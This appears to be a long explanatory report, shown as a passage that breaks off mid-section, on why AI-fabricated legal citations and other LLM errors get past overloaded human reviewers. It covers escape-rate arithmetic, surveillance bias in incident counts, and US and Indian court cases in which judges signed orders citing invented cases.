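# Where AI errors get past human review: courts, clinics and journals with too little capacity to check

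## How an AI error gets through an institution

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people watch what an AI system produces and step in when it is wrong. Courts, hospitals and scientific journals depend on it. Many lawyers, doctors and researchers now use large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and write answers to requests, and these systems make mistakes. Institutions mostly tolerate the mistakes because they assume somebody will notice them, whether a lawyer reading a brief before filing it, a doctor thinking about a suggested diagnosis before treating the patient, or a referee checking a manuscript's references.

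The strength of that assumption depends on who does the reading. A US federal judge has law clerks and a paid legal database, while a nurse who runs a rural clinic alone may have only a phone. Such differences are the basis for the claim examined here, that AI errors do their damage mainly where there is the least capacity to check, in lower courts, small hospitals and poor regions. If the claim is right, an AI tool's good record in a teaching hospital is weak evidence that it will be safe in a village clinic.

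A common error in this subject is the fabricated citation, a reference to a case, paper or passage that does not exist, often produced by an LLM. It usually has believable names and a believable year. Anyone with a database can expose it in a few minutes, so one that gets through was most likely never checked.

### Layers of review and what they need

A layer of review is one person or body that could catch an error before it takes effect. An invented case in a legal brief has to get past the lawyer who signs the brief, the opposing lawyer, the judge and perhaps an appeal court. A wrong dose has to get past a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse.

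All of these people review single outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this real-time oversight and argues that an institution also needs people who monitor the system over weeks and people who enforce the rules on it. In its hospital example, a radiologist corrects one AI-written report, a system designer notices that accuracy is drifting across many reports, and a compliance officer can order retraining. A small clinic that has someone to read each report may well have no one to track accuracy over time.

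Oversight capacity means the time, expertise, tools and authority a reviewer has to find and stop an error. Expertise means knowing the subject well enough to see when a fluent answer is wrong. Tools include evidence to check the answer against, such as a patient's record, a laboratory test or a case-law database, and a screen that shows the relevant information and lets the reviewer change it. Authority is the power to reject an answer without being penalized for it.

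Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers formally supervised every classification and could override it, but they had too many cases and too little training. The software also presented its results in a way that made them hard to judge, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' own handling of personal data, describes the case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

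Having plenty of one part of review capacity, such as expertise, does not make up for lacking another, such as time. Even an eminent cardiologist is a poor check with forty seconds per patient. The requirements also depend on the error. A reviewer with a database can expose a fabricated citation in a few minutes, but noticing that a real judgment does not support the argument requires a lawyer to read it. The same reviewer can therefore be good at catching one kind of error and bad at catching another.

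### The escape rate

The escape rate is the share of AI outputs that are wrong and pass every layer of review. If *e* is the model's error rate, and *d1*, *d2* and so on are the shares of errors that each layer catches, then

escape rate = e × (1 − d1) × (1 − d2) × …

Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time and two institutions each use it for 1,000 outputs. The strong setting has two checks that each catch 80% of the errors reaching them. The weak setting has one check that catches 20%. (These numbers are illustrative.)

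| Per 1,000 outputs | Strong setting | Weak setting |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the model makes | 50 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 48 | 10 |
| Errors that escape | 2 | 40 |
| Escape rate | 0.2% | 4% |

In the strong setting, the first check stops 40 of the 50 errors and the second stops 8 of the remaining 10, so 2 get through. Twenty times as many get through in the weak setting, although the model is the same and a developer who tested it alone would report 95% accuracy for both.

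By the same formula, improving the model alone would reduce the weak setting's 40 escapes to 2 only if the model's error rate fell from 5% to 0.25%. Adding a second check that also caught 20% of the errors reaching it would reduce escapes only to 32. Raising the single check's catch rate from 20% to 80% would reduce them to 10.

A much higher escape rate in weak settings supports the claim but doesn't settle it, because "mainly" refers to total damage. The total in each setting is roughly the number of outputs times the escape rate times the average harm per escaped error. If the strong setting used the model twenty times as often, it too would let 40 errors through. Harm also varies, since a fatal dose is irreversible while a higher court can sometimes reverse a bad judgment.

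The claim would be supported by a comparison showing that similar systems, or similar errors, do more harm where reviewers have less time, expertise, tools or authority. A case in which poorly resourced reviewers missed an error and a better-resourced one caught it would also help. The claim would be weakened if errors got past well-equipped reviewers about as easily as past poorly equipped ones. It would also be weakened if an AI system in a thinly staffed setting removed more errors than it added, because the fair comparison there is with the service people would have had without the system.

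### Caught errors and actual errors

Incident counts can hide the concentration of harm that the claim predicts, which makes the claim hard to test. In the middle row of the table, the strong setting catches 48 errors and the weak setting catches 10. If each institution records what it catches, an analyst comparing the records would conclude that the strong setting has almost five times the problem, when it actually lets through a twentieth as many errors.

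Epidemiologists call this surveillance bias. Tancredi, Cullati and Chiolero (2023), in *Screening and Surveillance Bias in Cancer*, define it as a difference in how often a condition seems to occur that is caused by how people detect it, not by the actual risk. Hospital infections show the same pattern. *Beyond the operating room*, a review of infections after bowel surgery, cites a study in which recorded infection rates were higher where auditing was better. According to *Beyond the Reported Numbers*, hospitals in south-east Romania differ so widely in the infections they report that diagnostic capacity and reporting culture are a more likely explanation than real differences in disease.

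*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages an AI incident must pass through before it enters a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, make a record that survives and pass the record to someone who reports it. The report then has to reach a database and fit its definitions. Some incidents are lost at each stage, and the losses compound. The paper's example of a case that would probably go unrecorded is a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern.

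*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, notes that incident databases rely on media coverage and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, does not break down its incidents by country and warns that its figures are not global.

The best-known count of fabricated citations is also incomplete. Damien Charlotin, a Paris-based researcher and law lecturer, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented. Charlotin says it does not track the "(necessarily wider) universe" of fake citations, in a description reprinted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*. The database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held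 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to figures that the legal-technology vendor Vaquill took from it.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count combines how readily people report errors, how much they use the technology and how often it does harm per use. The count may have risen because more lawyers are using LLMs and more judges are checking. It also includes only errors that somebody eventually found, so a court that never looks up citations adds no entries. These figures therefore don't show that errors tripled in under ten months, or that American courts are the worst at catching them.

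Surveillance bias does not prove the claim either. If few reports from poor regions counted as a sign of hidden harm, and many reports counted as a sign of visible harm, no evidence could count against the claim. A better test than waiting for reports is to check every item in a fixed sample of outputs or decisions and count the errors that reviewers missed.

### Why layers fail together

The escape-rate formula multiplies the layers' miss rates as if the layers were independent, so that the second check catches 80% of whatever the first one missed. Real layers are rarely independent, so the formula usually underestimates how many errors escape.

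Part of the reason is that some errors are hard for everybody to catch. Suppose 40 of the 50 errors in the strong setting are easy and 10 are hard, and each check catches 95% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Each check still catches 80% overall. Together, the two checks catch almost all the easy errors, but 8 of the 10 hard ones get past the first check and 6.4 get past both. About 6.5 errors escape in total, compared with the 2 expected from multiplying the overall miss rates, even though the two reviewers never spoke to each other.

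Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the general form for software, where one party writes code and another tests it. Let *b* be the chance that the writer makes an error in a given situation and *t* the chance that the tester misses it. The probability of an escape is then

average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when the writer and the tester tend to fail in the same situations. Ghanem proposes measuring it with the ratio of observed escapes to the number expected if their failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means independence, and a higher ratio means shared failure. For the two reviewers above, the ratio is about 3.3.

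A second AI system added as a check may share the weaknesses of the first. Ghanem reports an experiment in which Nogueira and colleagues gave 224 programming problems to twelve models and combined five of them by majority vote. The vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent models.

The other reason is trust, because a reviewer who knows that a colleague has already approved something reads it differently. Hospitals offer unusually good evidence on this, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021) reports on 298 nurses who were observed giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses. Only 36 of these (1%) got an independent check, while 92.5% got a "primed" one, in which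 the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second. Although the average double-check took 6.4 minutes, the researchers found no significant link between primed checks and fewer errors where the rules required double-checking (odds ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21).

Errors were less likely where double-checking was optional and nurses chose to do it (odds ratio 0.71). Perhaps people pay more attention to a check they have asked for. But nobody assigned the checks at random, so the nurses who asked, or the doses they asked about, may have been different to begin with.

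Nurses have understandable reasons for checking this way. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse were among the main obstacles to double-checking. It also describes earlier research in which each checker relied on the other and junior nurses hesitated to question a senior. An ethnographic study of children's wards, *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, calls the second check "performative at best". One nurse in that study saw no point in repeating the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts.

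Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's advice over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) observes that the EU's AI Act mentions it by name. For the formula, this means that even the first human layer may not be independent of the model. Ghanem makes this point about anyone who reads the machine's conclusion before forming a view, and suggests having people commit to a judgment first.

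Nuclear engineers have long allowed for such dependence between human actions. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park describe a standard method in which analysts adjust the failure probability of one action according to the action before it, on a five-step scale from zero to complete dependence. At zero dependence, the strong setting lets 2 errors through. At complete dependence, where the second reviewer approves whatever the first approved, it lets 10 through. The weak setting lets 40 through, so complete dependence reduces the strong setting's advantage from twentyfold to fourfold.

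The result can be even worse if the first reviewer also relaxes, expecting someone later to catch any mistake. Adding a layer of review can then make an institution less safe, because two checks that each catch only half the errors reaching them let 25% through, compared with 20% for one careful check that catches 80%.

### Oversight on paper

Review can eventually deteriorate into a step that remains in the procedure but catches no errors. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call it "fictional human oversight" when the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to exercise independent judgment. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in LLM applications, similarly distinguishes substantive review, in which someone questions the evidence and reasoning, from ceremonial review, in which someone only signs off. Review tends to become ceremonial when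 reviewers are overloaded or the output reads fluently, and fluency is what LLMs are best at. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that an approval step people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all".

A human review step that can't catch errors can also do harm. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when an institution makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Everyone else in the chain is then less careful because they rely on a safeguard that does not exist, and the person who signed off takes the blame.

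Recent work largely agrees on what a reviewer must have. Kasneci and Kasneci list expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection by the organisation, which is close to the four parts of oversight capacity if evidence counts as a tool and protection as a condition of authority. The EDPS adds the reviewer's intentions, which capacity leaves out. Its example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that from 2016 to 2019 compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices and could in theory override them, but many processed them without proper review because management's targets rewarded volume. Giving those staff better software would probably have changed little while the targets remained.

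A review layer that exists only on paper is hard to tell from a good one from the outside. If a doctor approves 98% of an AI system's suggestions, the system may be excellent or the doctor may have stopped reading, and Kasneci and Kasneci caution against confusing the two. They propose tracking the average review time, the rate of overrides and, most usefully, how many planted errors the reviewers find. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes the same idea, along with a cap on each reviewer's workload, occasional tests of how reviewers decide without the system, and a second, independent reviewer for decisions with serious consequences. Planted errors directly measure *d*, the share of errors a reviewer catches. If a reviewer stops 20 of 100 planted errors, *d* is 20% for that kind of mistake.

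Few people have done this outside the laboratory. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on the subject is conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks, and that research on how people oversee AI systems in real settings has only begun. Anyone studying a particular court or clinic therefore usually has to estimate *d* from the errors that were later discovered, and that sample depends on how hard people looked for them.

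## US courts: invented cases in orders signed by state and federal judges

In May 2024 a judge in DeKalb County, Georgia, signed a divorce order that relied on two court decisions that do not exist. American judges had been finding invented cases in lawyers' briefs for about a year by then, but one in a judge's own order was new. *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog run mostly by law professors, describes the appeal ruling as the first its author had seen in which a court noted that a judge had cited an invented case.

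### Shahid v. Esaam

Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce in April 2022. He notified his wife, Nimat Shahid, by publishing a public notice instead of having papers delivered to her, and the court granted the divorce that July. In October 2023 Shahid asked the court to reopen the case, saying that she had moved to Texas after the separation and that Esaam had not made a reasonable effort to find her.

Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, answered with a filing that cited seven cases. None of them appears to exist, according to Judge Watkins (2025) in *Shahid v. Esaam*, the later Georgia Court of Appeals ruling that describes these events. The trial court held a hearing and denied Shahid's request. The written order cites two of the seven cases and names Lynch as the person who prepared it. Judge Yolanda Parker-Smith signed it, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AI use in Georgia courts brings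 harsh consequences* (2025).

Shahid applied for permission to appeal and pointed out the two invented cases. Lynch's brief in reply ignored the point and cited 15 cases. Seven did not exist, and four were real but irrelevant to the points Lynch cited them for. One of the seven invented cases supported a request that Shahid pay Esaam's legal fees for the appeal, which Georgia law does not allow under the statute Lynch named.

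On 30 June 2025 the appeal court cancelled the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. It also fined Lynch $2,500, the most its rules allow, payable to Shahid. Watkins made no finding about who or what had put the false cases into the order, and wrote that the court could only speculate that AI had produced the brief. The errors closely resemble those LLMs make, but nobody proved that one was used.

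The appeal nearly failed for reasons unrelated to the citations. Shahid needed the court's permission to bring it, and the file contained no transcript of the hearing. Without a transcript, Georgia's appeal judges normally presume that the trial court followed the law, and they leave its findings alone. Shahid overcame that presumption because the invented cases were visible in the order itself. This would have been much harder if Lynch had drafted the same ruling around real but irrelevant decisions. Because appeal courts start by trusting the trial court, they are a weaker second check than their seniority suggests.

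### Orders that lawyers write for judges

A proposed order is a draft ruling that one side's lawyer writes for the judge to sign. Typically the judge announces a decision at the end of a hearing and asks a lawyer, often the winner's, to put it in writing. The other side may object to the wording. The judge then signs the draft, with or without edits, and it becomes the court's order. This saves a busy judge hours of drafting. The practice is common in many state courts, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's post, and California's appeal judges accept that trial courts "must often rely on the parties" for written orders.

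It also changes the judge's job from writing to reviewing. A judge who writes an order has to look up the law to cite it, but can skip that step without noticing when signing someone else's draft. Judges also tend to check a draft for something other than its sources. In the California case described below, the court approved the draft because it matched the ruling given orally at the hearing, but the cases it cited were fictitious.

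Georgia's courts have now dealt with this at least three times. The most serious instance involved Hannah Payne, who is serving life plus 13 years for murder and had asked for a new trial. A prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, drafted the order denying the request. Justice Land (2026), in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, wrote for the Georgia Supreme Court that nine citations in the order either did not exist or did not support the point they were cited for. After the justices confronted Leslie about them at oral argument, she admitted that she had drafted the order and the prosecution's briefs with AI and had not verified the cases. That admission makes *Payne* firmer evidence of an AI error than *Shahid*.

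Somebody apparently revised the proposed order in Payne before the trial judge signed it, but left the false citations in. Leslie's draft ran to 37 pages and the signed order to 33, according to Law&Crime, a legal news site, and Leslie told the justices that the draft had been revised. The Supreme Court suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months, cancelled the order and barred lawyers for either side from drafting the replacement. It also urged trial judges to review proposed orders with the possibility in mind that AI helped write them.

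Five weeks later the Georgia Court of Appeals found another order with an invented case, in Henry County Schools v. Grant. Three Black former school principals had sued their district for race discrimination, and their lawyer drafted the order that let the disputed claims go ahead. Berman's *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* reproduces the appeal court's list of the order's faults, which includes at least one invented case. The order also applied federal law where Georgia law governed, misquoted real cases, confused two kinds of legal claim and ignored binding precedent. The court called it "regrettable" that the trial judge had caught none of this. *Appeals Panel Flags AI Concerns As It Reverses Lower Court* (Elletson, 2026) reported that the court reversed the ruling and held the district immune from some of the claims.

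A careless lawyer could have made most of those errors without AI. The order would still have been wrong on the law even if the invented case had been removed, so it is hard to say how much of the damage AI caused. The order is better evidence about the review than about the tool, because a judge who tested the draft's reasoning would have had several chances to notice a problem.

### An error that the appeal court found and left in place

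The California case shows how an invented citation can seem more credible with each document that repeats it. The California Court of Appeal's *In re the Domestic Partnership of Torres Campos and Munoz* (2026) concerns two former partners' dispute over a dog named Kyra. Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody. Leslie Munoz opposed it and was represented without charge by a cousin, Roxanne Chung Bonar.

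Munoz had read a Reddit article about pet custody that described "Marriage of Twigg", supposedly a landmark 1984 California ruling. No such case exists, and the volume and page given for it belong to a criminal case, People v. Mozingo. Munoz cited Twigg in a sworn declaration. Bonar cited it in a letter, along with Teegarden, a real case name with a false citation and supposed holding. Torres's lawyer replied to Munoz's declaration without pointing out that Twigg was fictitious. The commissioner hearing the dispute ruled for Munoz and told Torres's lawyer to write the order, and the lawyer cited both cases in it.

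Torres appealed, missed a deadline and asked the appeal court to reinstate the case. Bonar opposed the request and cited Twigg and Teegarden again. The appeal judges denied the request, apparently without noticing anything odd. Torres's side did not report that the cases were invented until its second request. Bonar replied that the accusation was baseless and supplied a decision date and further references for Twigg, also fictitious. When the judges demanded a copy of the decision, Bonar admitted that there wasn't one.

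Bonar's explanation was that the citations were in the trial court's official record, so somebody must already have vetted them. Each participant seems to have made a similar assumption. In the escape-rate formula, the lawyer on each side, the commissioner and, at first, the appeal panel count as four almost completely dependent layers. In *Citation Laundering*, Mixon, a managing attorney at another district of the same court, uses the title phrase to describe how fake cases gain legitimacy by passing through real legal documents.

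In March 2026 the appeal court held that a judge who relies on invented cases abuses the court's discretion. It still upheld the order, ruling that Torres had forfeited the complaint by submitting the draft and never objecting to it. The judges fined Bonar $5,000 and ordered a report to the State Bar, according to Justia's *Animal / Dog Law Opinion Summaries*.

The forfeiture rule sensibly gives the parties a motive to report an error early, when the trial judge can fix it in minutes, and stops them from saving it for an appeal. But it relies on the parties' lawyers to check for errors. A client whose lawyer does not check loses the first layer of review and, as a result, review on appeal as well. The rule therefore does the most harm to people with weak representation, as the claim predicts. Still, this was a dispute over a dog, and the court noted that the commissioner might have reached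 the same result by proper reasoning.

It is also not entirely clear where AI was involved. Nobody established how the Reddit article's author arrived at Twigg. Bonar conceded only that AI tools may have supplied some of the later details, and told the judges about having no paid subscription to a legal research service at the time.

### Two federal judges with staff

Thin staffing does not seem to explain all of these errors. The most extravagant set of fabrications so far came from a federal judge's office, and federal trial judges have law clerks, usually recent law graduates, who research and draft for them.

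On 20 July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate of the Southern District of Mississippi temporarily blocked House Bill 1193, a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and two officials whom nobody had sued in those roles. The order also attributed to the law four phrases that are not in its text, including "critical race theory", and relied on declarations from four people who do not appear in the record and may not exist.

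Lawyers for the state complained two days later. Wingate's court replaced the order on the public docket with a corrected version, backdated to 20 July, and gave no explanation. The state asked the court to restore the original alongside the new one, but the court refused and called the errors "clerical". The corrected version still cited an invented appeal ruling, which Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, identifies as Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk. The news site Mississippi Today had publicly questioned that citation the same month.

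Wingate explained the episode in October 2025, after Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, demanded an account. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, on an early draft. The office had a standard review procedure and people to carry it out, but the draft had gone onto the docket without that review. Wingate called it "a lapse in human oversight".

That account explains the first version of the order better than the second. By the time Wingate's office prepared the correction, the state had told it that the order contained fabrications. An obvious response was to look up every case in the order, but either nobody did or somebody did it badly. A lack of staff or tools doesn't explain this. A lack of authority partly explains why the citation stayed in the order so long, since the state's lawyers could see the errors but could only ask the judge who had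 made them to correct them.

When the Fifth Circuit, the region's federal appeal court, heard the state's appeal in 2026, one judge asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. On 22 October 2026 the panel cancelled the longer-lasting injunction that Wingate had issued after the first order. It also had the case moved to another judge, a power it described as extraordinary and rarely used. In the opinion, Judge Jerry Smith called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least". He added in a footnote that the panel was lucky to have the original order, which survived in the file only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion.

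The panel did not decide whether the Mississippi law is constitutional. The teachers and students who sued may be right, but in the meantime they have lost their injunction because of how the judge's office worked.

Bloomberg Government reported that Wingate was one of two federal judges Grassley called out for faulty rulings. The other was Julien Neals in New Jersey, who withdrew an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit in July 2025, within weeks of issuing it, after a lawyer in the case pointed out false quotations and misreported outcomes. Neals later explained that an intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the office's policy, and that the draft had gone out before the usual review. Here too, the office had enough people to check the draft.

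These two cases count against the simple claim that with more staff, fewer errors get past review. A larger office has more people to check a draft, but also more who can paste something into it. The comparison looks different if it is based on how quickly someone found the errors rather than on who made them.

| Order | Who put the false material in | Who found it | Time until a court undid it |
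|---|---|---|---|
| Shahid (state court, divorce) | Apparently the winning side's lawyer | The losing side, on appeal | 13 months |
| Payne (state court, murder) | The prosecutor | Supreme Court justices | 8 months |
| Torres Campos (state court, dog custody) | The losing side's lawyer, using the other side's cases | The losing side, on its second try on appeal | Never |
| Wingate (federal court, education law) | A law clerk | The state's lawyers, in two days | Days for most of it, 15 months for the rest |

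Wingate's errors were found quickly because the opposing party was a state government with its own legal department and a strong reason to read every line. They were also unusually easy to spot, since any party to a case knows who the other parties are. In a divorce or custody dispute, the opposing lawyer may be a cousin working for free. A court's ability to catch errors therefore depends partly on the people who appear before it, and their capacity to check varies at least as much as the number of clerks. Four orders are too few to establish this as a rule, and all four are ones whose errors somebody eventually caught.

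### Who files invented cases

The orders above are the few known instances in which a false citation got past a judge. Far more often, a judge or an opposing lawyer catches it in the brief. Most of what is known about who files such briefs comes from Damien Charlotin's database. Most of the decisions in it involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026), written for the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes court records. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counted 1,058 cases in the United States alone at the start of June, about 60% of them from people without lawyers and 40% from lawyers.

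For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, an analysis from Stanford, Pfefferkorn downloaded the American entries in October 2025, kept the 114 in which a lawyer or paralegal was responsible, and looked up the size of each firm. The cases involved 129 firms and government offices. Of these, 65 were lawyers practising alone and 51 were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, together 90% of the total. Only two had more than a thousand lawyers.

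The 90% means little unless we know what share of all lawyers work in such firms, and Pfefferkorn says only that small and solo practices dominate the profession. The claim is still plausible, because a lawyer who works alone has no colleague to read the brief before it goes out and may not subscribe to a legal database, which would make the lawyer's own check weaker.

The headline figure of 90% can't show how overrepresented small firms are without the share of all lawyers filing in court who work alone or in firms of up to 25. If that share were also 90%, the result would show no difference between small firms and large ones. If it were 75%, lawyers in small firms would appear at three times the rate of the others (90/75 against 10/25), and if it were 60%, at six times the rate. Pfefferkorn also counted firms rather than lawyers. Since most law firms are small, a list of firms would contain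 mostly small ones even if every lawyer in the country were equally careless. A modest excess among small firms still seems likely.

Pfefferkorn's data on software also suggest that better tools may not solve the problem. Only 34 of the 114 cases identified the AI tool. ChatGPT was involved in 18 of those, Westlaw's AI tools in six and Lexis's in three. Westlaw and Lexis are the two main commercial research services, which well-equipped firms pay for. The UNC Law Library cites a 2025 test in which legal research systems of this type gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time.

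It is also unclear how many AI-written documents people without lawyers file. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two Californian counties, excluding debt collection cases. If people without lawyers also file most of the AI-written documents, their 60% share of the caught errors may reflect heavy use more than poor checking. Fines are unlikely to change their behaviour much, because courts seldom impose them. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* found that courts had fined at least 24 of the American litigants without lawyers in Charlotin's database since the second half of 2023.

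The largest distortion in the counts is that federal courts are overrepresented. About 720 of the 1,058 American cases in June came from federal courts and about 340 from state courts, although state courts handle the great majority of the country's litigation. Lexis and Westlaw attach warnings to decisions that discuss suspect citations, and the federal share of those decisions is even higher, at 673 of 889 on Lexis and 645 of 797 on Westlaw. Surveillance bias is a more likely explanation than state litigants being so much more careful. Federal judges may catch more of these errors, or may more often write a decision about them that reaches a database, but the counts can't show which.

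The Payne order shows how incomplete the record can be. The data Pfefferkorn downloaded on 9 October 2025 contained no American case in which a prosecutor was responsible. But on 12 September the trial judge in Payne had already signed an order, written by the prosecutor, Leslie, that kept a woman's murder conviction in place. The justices did not confront Leslie until five months after the download.

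### How little anyone knows about state judges' resources

The usual explanation for the signed orders is that state trial judges are overloaded, which is probably right, but the evidence is thin. Neither Watkins nor Land records the trial judge's caseload or whether a clerk read the draft, and California's remark about having to rely on the parties includes no numbers. No comparison of orders from trial courts with and without clerks supports the explanation either.

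Federal judges also complain of overload. Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo, who has one of the country's busiest dockets in Laredo, Texas, wrote that there were "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations", according to Bloomberg Government. About 633,000 civil cases were pending in the federal courts in 2025. State and federal courts therefore differ only in how overloaded they are, and nobody seems to have measured that difference.

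Time pressure is a poor excuse for not checking any single order, but looking up every case in every order is hard to fit in. If a judge signs 20 proposed orders a week with ten citations each, and each look-up takes two minutes, the checks would take almost seven hours a week, nearly all of it spent confirming that real cases are real. When a judge skips the checks, the cases usually turn out to be real anyway, and before LLMs they almost always did.

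### What automatic citation checking can catch

Software can do the look-ups in seconds without AI. The software first picks out each citation, which in the US consists of a case name and the volume and page of a published series. It then looks up the volume and page in a database, reports any that do not exist, and compares the case name with the one in the database. Marriage of Twigg would have failed the name comparison, since the page cited belongs to People v. Mozingo.

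The harder steps require the text of the decision. The software searches it for any words the brief quotes, and a language model assesses whether the decision supports the lawyer's point. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested this in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, using 1,300 excerpts. Most came from federal appeal briefs written between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers commonly used LLMs. The researchers planted five types of error and measured how many each checker found. OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) got the best result when it could search legal databases and the web before answering.

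| Type of error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The volume and page belong to a different case | 97.1% |
| The quoted words are not in the decision | 82.6% |
| The decision does not support the point | 84.0% |
| The page number for the quotation or point is wrong | 18.2% |

The last figure is low because free databases often lack the official page numbers, so a better model would not raise it much. Newer models have probably improved on the two figures above it.

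At these rates a checker would have flagged all or nearly all of the seven invented cases in Lynch's appeal brief, and probably three of the four irrelevant ones. That is far better than the trial court did with two. But the checker would miss about one in six real decisions cited for a false point, and a judge who had come to trust the software would be less likely to read them. The catch rates also leave out false alarms, which somebody would have to investigate.

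A citation checker would miss some of the worst errors in these cases. It would have caught the Cousins case in Wingate's order but not the 11 invented plaintiffs or the four declarations, which somebody has to compare with the court's own file. Part of the problem in Henry County Schools was that the order left out a binding precedent, and a tool that checks only the citations on the page would not detect the omission.

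A checker is also only as reliable as its database. Free databases are incomplete, so a real but obscure case can look invented, and people without lawyers are the most likely to depend on them. Paid databases have also included invented cases. In 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined two New York lawyers in Mata v. Avianca, the first well-known case of this kind, and attached one of their invented decisions to his ruling as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the fake decision into their systems, with working links, and took several days to remove it, according to the UNC Law Library.

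The evidence so far suggests that citations will still need checking as models improve. Liu and colleagues gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight successive versions of the free ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 of the citations it produced. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, a higher rate than some earlier versions. At that rate, a brief with 15 citations, the number in Lynch's, would contain about one invented case on average.

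Courts do not yet seem to use such software routinely. Liu and colleagues suggest that courts "could explore" it, and the nearest precedent they mention is a project in which Stanford and Los Angeles County screen default judgments for defects. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to the basic check. The Free Law Project offers free tools for it, and Charlotin's checker, PelAIkan, handled three documents a month for free in June 2026, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

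Courts have instead put the duty to check on whoever files the document. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (Emadi, 2026), which a trial judge in Fulton County, Georgia, issued after Payne, requires a certification for proposed orders as well as briefs. Ellerbe (2026), a judge of the same court, warns that lack of time will not count as an excuse.

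A certificate makes it easier to punish a lawyer afterwards, and signing it may remind a careless one to check the citations. But it adds no new review, because the person who certifies the citations is the same person who failed to check them. Georgia's Supreme Court already required lawyers to check their filings carefully when Leslie submitted a brief to it with nine authorities that the prosecution later had to withdraw.

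## India: invented judgments that passed a tribunal and its appeal body

In most of the American cases, the invented citations first appeared in a lawyer's filing or draft order, where the other side could have spotted them before a judge signed an order. In two Indian cases, the judges apparently found the citations in their own research, and the parties first saw them in the finished decision. India's higher courts have since disagreed about whether such a decision should stand.

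### Four invented judgments in a property suit

Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao is a property dispute that began in 2019 in Vijayawada, Andhra Pradesh. The trial court appointed a lawyer, known as an advocate commissioner, to inspect the site and report whether the disputed land lay inside a plot that one of the defendants had bought. Gummadi and another defendant asked the court to strike out the report, alleging that the commissioner had colluded with the plaintiffs and ignored a High Court instruction to bring a surveyor.

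A junior civil judge refused on 19 August 2025. She held that the report was one piece of evidence among others and that the defendants could challenge it at trial. According to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags Trial Court Citing “AI-Generated Fake Judgments”, Terms It Misconduct* (2026), she supported this with four purported Supreme Court decisions, none of which exists. Both higher courts later reproduced her list with one decision dated 1071, about nine centuries before the first volume of the law reports that supposedly contain it. The date may have been her typing error, but neither court remarked on it.

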